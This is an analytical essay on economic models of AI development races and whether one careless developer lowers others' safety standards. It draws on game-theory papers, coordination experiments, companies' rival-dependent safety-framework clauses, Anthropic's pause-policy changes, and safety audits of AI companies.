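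Suppose ten identical people share the good. Under the sum rule, one person's extra unit of effort benefits all ten, but that person counts only their own tenth of the benefit and so stops too early. Under the weakest-link rule, the level rises only if all ten add a unit. Each person then contributes one unit and gets one person's benefit, so an increase that is worthwhile for each of them is also worthwhile for the group. Nobody can give less and still enjoy the level set by the others, because giving less lowers the level for everyone. Hirshleifer used this to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported laboratory results that agreed with the theory.

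A low level of giving is as stable as a high one, because if one person gives nothing, whatever the others give is wasted. Hirshleifer thought people would naturally settle on the best stable level. That is more plausible when everyone knows the others' costs. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found that when costs are private, even the best stable outcome is inefficient.

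If care over AI were only a good of this kind, developers who all feared a catastrophe would take a fair amount of care without being forced to. But a developer that takes more care may also lose customers or the lead to a rival.

### Adding a prize for looseness

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) keeps the weakest-link rule for the catastrophe and adds a contest. Each of N players chooses a level of looseness, x, which for AI measures how much the system may do independently. All players face the same unknown critical level, and any player who reaches it causes a catastrophe for everyone. F(x) is the chance that the critical level is no higher than x. The loosest player would reach it first, so the chance of catastrophe is F(x_max), where x_max is the highest level anyone chooses.

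If there is no catastrophe, player i wins a prize with probability x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α). The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. When α is near zero, all players have about the same chance of winning, and when it is very large, the loosest player almost always wins. A catastrophe is worth −1 to every player, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and winning is worth π_i to player i. A player with π = 0.5 values winning half as much as they fear catastrophe. Players can differ in π, and player N has the highest.

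If two players have α = 2, with one at x = 1 and the other at x = 2, the stricter player wins with probability 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Loosening to x = 2 raises this to 50%, and the chance of catastrophe stays at F(2) because the rival is already at x = 2. Any player stricter than the loosest rival can gain in this way, so the players can settle only where all of them are equally loose. This holds even for players who care little about winning, though not for one with π = 0, who would gain nothing by loosening. Polborn finds that attitude in the physicist Arthur Compton's first reaction to the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the ocean, which was that accepting Nazi rule would be better than taking the chance.

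Going above the common level is another matter, because it raises the chance of catastrophe for everyone, including the player who does it. The player with the highest π has the most to gain from taking that step. If even this player prefers to stay put, so do all the others, and π_N alone decides which common levels can last. A common level x* below the maximum can last only if

((N − 1)/N²) · (π_N/(1 + π_N/N)) · α ≤ ε(x*).

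The right side, ε, is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when looseness rises by 1%. In Polborn's example, raising looseness from 100 to 101 lowers the chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.588, a 2% fall, so ε is 2. The left side measures the temptation to loosen a little further. Restraint lasts only where a small increase in looseness lowers the chance of survival enough to outweigh that temptation.

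Polborn also works out the case where F rises in a straight line. Then ε equals F/(1 − F), and if L stands for the left side, the lowest risk that satisfies the condition is L/(1 + L). With α = 2, the figures are:

| Players | Highest π | Left side | Lowest risk that can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 16.0% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.086 | 8.4% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.30 | 23.1% |

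These are the best outcomes possible. Everyone being as loose as possible is always stable too, because a player who tightens alone falls behind without making anybody safer. If α is large enough, this is the only stable outcome, however small the prize is compared with the catastrophe.

### Why more players can mean less recklessness, and when they don't

The first three rows of the table conflict with the usual view of competition. With more rivals, a slightly looser player is less likely to beat all of them, so the gain from loosening shrinks. The loss does not shrink as much, because dying in a catastrophe is just as bad for the player however many rivals there are. Polborn concludes that two is the worst number of competitors, provided that π_N is at most 1.

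The effect is weaker than the condition suggests, because the condition rules out only gains from small steps. For ten players with π = 0.5, it would allow a risk of 7.9%, but at that level the keenest player would gain by jumping to about 10%. The lowest risk at which no player would gain from either a small step or a jump is the 8.4% in the table. The gap is much larger when a small lead is decisive. With π = 0.1 and α = 30, values that Polborn also uses, the condition gives a risk of 42% for two players and 21% for ten. Allowing for jumps leaves the two-player figure unchanged but raises the ten-player figure to about 34%.

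A more serious problem is that the comparison holds π_N fixed, even though a larger group is more likely to contain someone unusually eager to win. In the last row of the table, nine players with π = 0.5 and one with π = 2 run a higher risk than two players with π = 0.5. The left side for ten players reaches the two-player figure of 0.20 once the most eager player has a π of 1.25, which is 2.5 times that of the others.

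How likely that is depends on how widely players differ. If π follows a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.96 on the log scale, the median value of the highest π is 2.5 times as large among ten players as among two. That standard deviation lies between the narrow (0.5) and wide (1.5) spreads used earlier for holders' risks. Ten players would tend to be safer than two if the spread were narrower than 0.96, and more dangerous if it were wider.

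An outlier therefore does more damage in this model than in the calculation with fixed care. If the player with π = 2 left the group of ten, the other nine could settle at a risk of about 9% instead of 23%. But nobody could identify that player by watching the ten, because the model predicts that when a single competitor sets the standard, all of them are equally careless.

### When only the winner's safety counts

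Armstrong and colleagues, whose model of a race to build the first AI illustrated the first-developer rule, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of teams. In their model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

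Their formulas cover teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity between teams raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams does the same, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. For example, when μ (the importance of skill) is 4 and e (enmity) is 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

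Risk is lowest in every case when the teams do not know one another's capabilities or their own, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level according to its lead over the second team, Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to full safety. A close runner-up therefore makes the leader careless, while a team further behind has no influence, even if it is far more reckless.

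The two models differ on the effect of adding players because they make different assumptions about who can cause the catastrophe. In the version without information, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the added danger matters only if that team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. Adding teams therefore reduces the expected harm from cutting safety without changing the benefit. In Polborn's model, the least careful player endangers everyone no matter who wins the prize, so adding players reduces the benefit of cutting safety while most of the harm remains.

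Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, modeled a case between these extremes, a two-player race in which the overall risk depends on a weighted sum of the winner's safety and the loser's. They found that, for plausible weights, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety counts for more. One reason is that losers tend to be less capable players who have taken fewer precautions. Another is that each player relies on the other's precautions, the free riding that Hirshleifer expected wherever contributions add up. They also found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. In less decisive races, public information often reduces the danger, because players who discover they are far apart compete less.

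Ignoring the developers who lose the race is easier to defend for loss of control than for misuse or accidents, because a losing developer's frontier model can still do harm in those two ways.

### Races in more recent models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to reach AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk, which differs from Polborn's earlier finding about the number of firms. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris,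 2026).

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that laboratories race harder when there are more of them. A new entrant gives each laboratory another rival to take the prize from, and each then bears a smaller part of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan's scenario uses illustrative figures from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe when three laboratories race. Laboratories put 11% of their computing power into making models more capable when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. This calculation divides a fixed amount of danger among the laboratories. If each newcomer adds its own danger instead, laboratories may put less into research as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan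 calculated, from one laboratory to five.

In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, while a rule binding all three would reduce it to 6%. If the other two did not react at all, the risk would still fall to 61%, based on adding up the hazards in Gan's formula. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the careful laboratory reducing its own hazard. If the risk depended only on the most reckless laboratory, and the other two did not react, this restraint would not lower the risk.

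In the models so far, players choose once and cannot respond to what they see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment while knowledge about safety advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has run ahead of that knowledge, so that firm sets the risk for both. The paper concentrates on equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. When the danger is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. When it is high, the firms can sustain a safe pace and permanent racing is no longer stable. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns slightly less than it would by racing at once (0.3396 versus 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit rate). If firms can hide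 new capabilities for a time, cheating becomes more profitable and a safe pace becomes harder to sustain.

Firms can race to disaster merely because they suspect a rival is reckless, even if none is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each suspect the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and that learn only after a delay whether the other has stopped. The paper focuses on a case in which two sensible firms would both stop immediately if each were sure the other would. With little trust, every equilibrium leads to certain disaster. With moderate trust, stopping and racing are both possible, and with high trust two sensible firms very rarely race forever. A public belief that some developer will never hold back could therefore cause much of the damage that such a developer would.

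Differences in safety can also give the more careful player a reason to hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "Saviour's Trap" for two racers whose systems carry different risks of misalignment, in which the difference itself makes it more valuable to finish first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can push firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also hold back so that a rival does the risky experimenting for them.

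### What the models leave out

Players in Polborn's model converge because, under the worst-holder rule, risk depends only on the least careful player, so a second player can become equally careless without adding danger. This rule is the assumption most open to doubt. If each player's carelessness creates a separate risk, the stricter player has a reason not to follow, and differences in care can last.

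Suppose α = 1, one player has π = 0.1, the other has π = 0.5, and x is measured by the risk it creates. Under the worst-holder rule, both settle at 9.1% in the best case. Under the independent rule, each player's best choice satisfies x/(1 − x) = πs(1 − s)/(1 + πs), where s is that player's chance of winning if both survive. The first player then settles at about 1.7% and the second at about 5.8%. The less careful player still creates most of the risk, but no longer leads the other to take as much risk as it does.

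Polborn's main model also leaves out the financial costs of care, so the only drawback of tightening is a weaker position in the contest. Polborn adds that if x were something players had to pay for, such as investment in the technology, those who valued winning much less than the keenest player might stay below that player's level. Testing and security also cost money, but this encourages recklessness, since a company that neglects them saves on staff and computing. Some customers, however, will pay for a model they can trust, and a company whose model leaks their data is the only company that suffers for it. Where care wins business or prevents private losses, a company has reasons to stay careful whatever its rivals do.

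Polborn notes that if players move one after another, only the best of the stable outcomes survives, because the first mover can choose a moderate level and expect the rest to match it. This would remove the danger that players are all reckless only because each expects the others to be, but the lower limit set by π_N would remain.

The players described so far face no regulator. In Polborn's model, a limit that binds everyone lowers the risk directly, but a limit that binds only the careful players can either lower the risk or raise it above what it would be with no limit. The two players in the first row of the table settle at 16.7%. If one of them is held to 5%, the other can win with less looseness and chooses about 10%, so the risk falls, at the expense of the player who was held back. In the group of ten with one keen player, holding the other nine to 8% raises the risk. The keen player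 goes from 23% to about 30%, because outdoing the other nine now brings a 61% chance of the prize.

Even a safety rule that applies to every developer may fall short if it doesn't limit speed. In September 2026, five AI developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to set up safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it places no limit on speed. In Gan's scenario, requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the laboratories respond by racing faster.

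The models also concern rivals for a prize, which fits frontier developers better than it fits the people who download their models. Someone running an open-weight model on a rented server is seldom competing with OpenAI, and has no reason to take less care because a stranger does. Auditors have measured differences in care among developers. If such differences last, they would be evidence against full convergence on the least careful developer's standard, though they could also mean that developers are still converging.

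## Whether one careless participant makes the others less careful

Economists have tested part of this prediction on people. In a minimum-effort game, each player picks a number without knowing what the others will pick, and earns an amount that depends on that number and on the lowest number in the group. Higher numbers represent more effort, and effort above the group's lowest costs the player money and achieves nothing, as with Hirshleifer's weakest-link goods. Nobody wins a prize for beating the others, so rivalry can't explain any drop in effort.

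### Large groups fall to the bottom and pairs do not

In the experiment of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, players chose a whole number from 1 to 7 in each round. Each player's earnings in dollars were

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − 0.10 × (own choice).

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any of the seven levels can last once everyone has chosen it, although all players would prefer that everyone choose 7.

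Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, gives the results. Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played, and after the third round the lowest choice in every group was 1. Of 14 fixed pairs, in which the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 reached 7. Weber also combined the fifth-round results of several experiments with the same seven choices:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
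|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Group size matters this much because small doubts about each person add up. If a player thinks each of the others is 90% likely to choose 7 and will otherwise choose 1, choosing 7 in a pair earns $1.18 on average, compared with a guaranteed $0.70 for choosing 1. In a group of fifteen, the chance that all fourteen others choose 7 is 0.9^14, or 23%, so choosing 7 earns only $0.37 on average. The player would need to be about 95% sure of each of the others for 7 to be worth the risk. A group can therefore fall to the lowest choice even if nobody in it is careless by nature, and Weber notes that the large groups never recovered.

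### What kept the lowest choice high

Weber suspected that real organisations manage better because they start small. Weber's experiment used the same game with every payoff 40 cents lower. Two students played for several rounds, and others then joined, usually one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. Once they reached twelve players, three of these groups still had a lowest choice of 7 for at least two rounds, and two more stayed at 3 or above for at least two rounds. The other four had fallen to 1 by their fourth round at that size. All five groups that began with twelve people fell to 1.

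Growth alone did not help. In three further sessions, newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing of the earlier rounds, and every group was at 1 by the time it had eight members. At least six of the ten newcomers in each session chose less than 7 the first time they played, so no single person caused the result. The evidence that growth works when newcomers can see the group's history is only suggestive. If each group counts as one observation, a difference as large as that between the nine grown groups and the five that started large would arise by chance almost one time in ten.

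In one of the nine groups, the lowest choice repeatedly fell by one when people joined. After a while, several players expected this and lowered their own choices in advance, a pattern that is relevant to the company documents below.

Other remedies had mixed success. According to Weber, communication helps small groups, but large groups have trouble coordinating even with it. Changing the payoffs has improved results in groups of seven or eight. Exclusion works better, because when players can choose whom to interact with, those who choose high numbers shut out those who choose low ones, who then learn to choose high numbers. Groups of any size have reached the top level this way, and players earned 40 to 60% more than in games without that choice. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to deny a careless developer customers, chips or cloud services, but nobody could do this to people who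 have already downloaded a model and own the hardware to run it.

These games show that people lower their effort to match a low minimum, or because they fear one. They cannot show whether the weakest-link rule applies to AI companies, because the experimenters built it into the payoffs. The players were mostly students who risked about a dollar a round, chose anonymously and learned the group's lowest choice within minutes. AI companies decide over months, know who their rivals are but see little of their precautions, and answer to courts, customers and their own staff. Some differences from the games encourage care, and others, such as the prize for getting ahead, discourage it. Companies' written statements about their rivals are more direct evidence.

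### Clauses that depend on rivals

In their safety frameworks, some developers reserve the right to relax the safeguards they promise for dangerously capable models if a rival with a similar model has weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, compared the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025 for GovAI, a research organisation in London. At least six of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, judged risk relative to competitors' models, openly or by implication. The provisions of four of these companies, as they stood then, were:

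| Developer and date of framework | When the provision applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust its own if this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, but must say so publicly and stay "more protective than the other AI developer" |
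| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully different in capability from "other publicly available models that have weaker security" | Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security level |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophic scenario could occur without "this particular model" | Meta does not count the model as reaching its critical threshold |

Meta's wording is the broadest because it puts the comparison into the definition of a dangerous model, while the other three companies describe exceptions to a rule. On a plain reading, Meta's model would not count as critical if a rival's model already made the same attack possible, so Meta would have no exception to announce. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

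OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both reasoned from the worst-holder rule, which says that the least careful holder sets the risk. OpenAI wrote that a rival's unprotected system could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Google DeepMind wrote that its security recommendations would be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applied them. Williams and colleagues reply that an attacker may not know which model is the weakest, may find it hard to switch, or may do more damage with two models than with one. The rule also does not apply to accidents, because their risks add up across companies.

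A company that wants to use such a clause also has to judge a rival's safeguards from outside, though some are secret and others leave no visible trace in a model's behaviour. OpenAI's promise to stay above the other developer would prevent a downward spiral if companies judged each other accurately. Suppose instead that two companies each underestimate the other's safeguards by 10%, and they take turns setting their own 5% above their estimate of the other's. Each adjustment then puts a company at 94.5% of its rival's true level (1.05 × 0.9). After ten adjustments, safeguards are at 57% of their original level, even though the company making each change believed it was the more careful one.

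These clauses spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with government. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with the much broader clause in the table. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April.

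### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Anthropic also promised in its early policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. People still argue about how firm that promise was. In comments on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one side pointed to earlier writing about such policies that discussed "escape clauses". The other thought it would be odd to read "we will delay" as applying only if other groups delayed too.

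Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the recommendations. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

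- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

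The word "all" gives the least careful competitor a great deal of influence. If four of five rivals with highly capable models had excellent safeguards and the fifth had poor ones, the policy would not oblige Anthropic to delay until it matched the four. The commitment that applies when Anthropic is ahead is unlikely to cover this case, because leading US developers are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match any rival's clearly better safeguard if the cost is similar, but not necessarily to delay for it. In April 2026, it added that it might also pause in cases that none of these commitments cover.

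Anthropic said it made the change because, if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic was reacting to carelessness it expected, like the students who lowered their choices before a newcomer had played. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

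In a post explaining the revision, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition. It wrote that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards it had planned for later models. RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible", so a promise to pause until the company met such a standard could have meant stopping indefinitely, even if it had no rivals.

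### The charge of moving the goalposts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, asked seven outside reviewers to assess nine AI companies in 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Several of them hold strong views on AI risk, but Anthropic's own documents confirm that it did this. A promise to pause gives little protection if the company withdraws it as the threshold gets closer, because the promise would not have restricted the company before then.

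The companies answer that if one of them paused alone, the least careful developer would take the lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that one company could slow down without help from regulators.

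This answer is strongest if the first-developer rule holds and the company that pauses is more careful than those that would overtake it. It is weaker if each developer adds its own risk, as in Gan's model, where one laboratory that slowed down alone still reduced the total danger. Any company can also make this argument. If three companies each believe that the other two are less careful, all three will conclude that they must keep going, and at least two of them will be wrong about being the most careful.

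### A six-week delay and what it bought

Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

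In terms of time, the delay bought very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thought this slightly too low. Six weeks is 42 days, so at most about 7% of the delay would carry through, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated the effect of such waits on the arrival of superintelligence, using the AI Futures Project's model:

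| Measure | Estimate by | Median or projected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
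| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

All of these figures come from one group's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. The mathematician Häggström (2026) says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is inadequate almost beyond words.

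A delay can be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same date. Six weeks of security work, for example, could make the next model harder to steal. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a bigger sacrifice than waiting. Investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. Care may cost a company less than its executives fear, or investors may not have expected this much care to cost anything.

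The delay is still a counterexample to the simplest version of the weakest-link argument. Anthropic's policy did not require it to wait, no rival had promised to do the same, and it gave up part of a short lead. But the counterexample is small, because the wait delayed dangerous capabilities by two days, and by early December it was too soon to know whether other companies would use the six weeks to catch up or take similar steps themselves.

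### Copying or common pressure

If developers were copying a careless rival, one company would lapse first, and the others would then lower their standards towards that company's and cite its lapse as their reason. If they were all responding to the same competition, they would loosen their standards at around the same time without blaming a particular company. The record fits the second explanation better. Anthropic named no careless rival when it gave up its promise to pause, and wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It was also the first of the six companies to adopt a broad clause that depends on what rivals do, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers rank it highest for safety overall. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies likewise wrote that each company is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

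There has probably been some copying as well, but the company copied was Anthropic. Within months of its first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them. He has an interest in this account, though the frameworks are public. The rival-dependent clauses spread among the same companies within about six months of Anthropic's, but the dates alone cannot show whether the later companies copied Anthropic or reached the same conclusion under the same pressure.

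Public agreement among AI companies is easier to find than matching conduct. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed by that night. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to acting alone on only one measure, giving outside evaluators access to its work. Limits on speed were to depend on coordination between companies, and some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

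A careless developer could influence others much more in future than it has so far. Several leading companies have now written down when a rival's weak safeguards would excuse weaker safeguards of their own, and one of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depends on every relevant competitor being careful. Companies have already loosened commitments for fear of a reckless rival. If a developer with visibly poor safeguards had a model as capable as the leaders', these companies would have grounds to lower their actual safeguards too.

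## Audits of developers' safety policies and disclosures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose reviewers accused AI companies of moving the goalposts, grades nine of those companies. The institute collected public documents, benchmark results, press reports and survey answers up to 3 June 2026 and sorted them under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven specialists in AI research and governance then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six, counting an F as 0, a C as 2 and an A as 4.

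| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The institute's scorecard gives OpenAI a C, although its text calls the same score a C+.

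No company in the table is clearly a low outlier. The lowest score is 0.55 below the median of 0.88, while the highest is 1.78 above it, and the unusual companies are the three at the top. But the scale could hide a low outlier, because a company that ignores a problem entirely gets the same F as one that just misses a D-.

Grades differ most in governance and accountability, from a B for Anthropic to an F for Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Grades differ least in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI did best there with a D+, and six companies failed. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, which beat the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. If the first developer to build such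 a system decides the outcome for everyone, a careful company getting there first would help less than one might hope.

### Changes between editions

xAI fell from fourth place in the winter 2025 edition to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Four companies had shared a D in the winter, so small differences decided places four to seven. The method also changed a little. The institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use, one reviewer joined the panel, and xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition.

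Reviewers also gave xAI low grades because they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team and found "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous capabilities. Its procedures did not link crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release. Meta had published a fuller safety framework and run more internal and external tests, although reviewers criticised it for suppressing staff dissent.

Over these six months, Anthropic kept its C+ while xAI and DeepSeek dropped from D to F. This widening gap runs against Polborn's model of competition, which predicts that all developers end up as careless as the one most eager to win. Six months is a short time, and the leaders did weaken their pause promises, but the index shows no sign that they are falling to the level of the lowest.

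### What twelve companies promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They assessed only written commitments, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%.

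They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best promise that any of the twelve had made on each criterion, and found that it was 54%. The ceiling can be higher than any single company's score. Suppose one company scores 90% on the first of two criteria and 10% on the second, and another does the reverse. Each averages 50%, but a company that copied the stronger promise on each criterion would score 90%.

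| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Measures to reduce risk | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The 36 points between the median and the ceiling come from promises that at least one company has already made, so a company that declines to make them can't easily call them impossible. No company has made the promises that would earn the other 46 points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the large gap in governance reflects a failure to adopt familiar practices, such as the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. In risk analysis even the ceiling is low, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods for frontier AI.

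The ceiling probably overstates what a frontier developer could readily adopt. It takes the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, which favors any scores that were too generous. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, and such a company may commit to a measure easily because it seldom has to carry it out. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% both for its risk committee and for its commitment to external audits. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

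Measures against loss of control were the weakest part of the plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6%, consistent with the index's poor grades for existential safety. Every company scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. The frameworks therefore give no usable figure for p, a company's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe.

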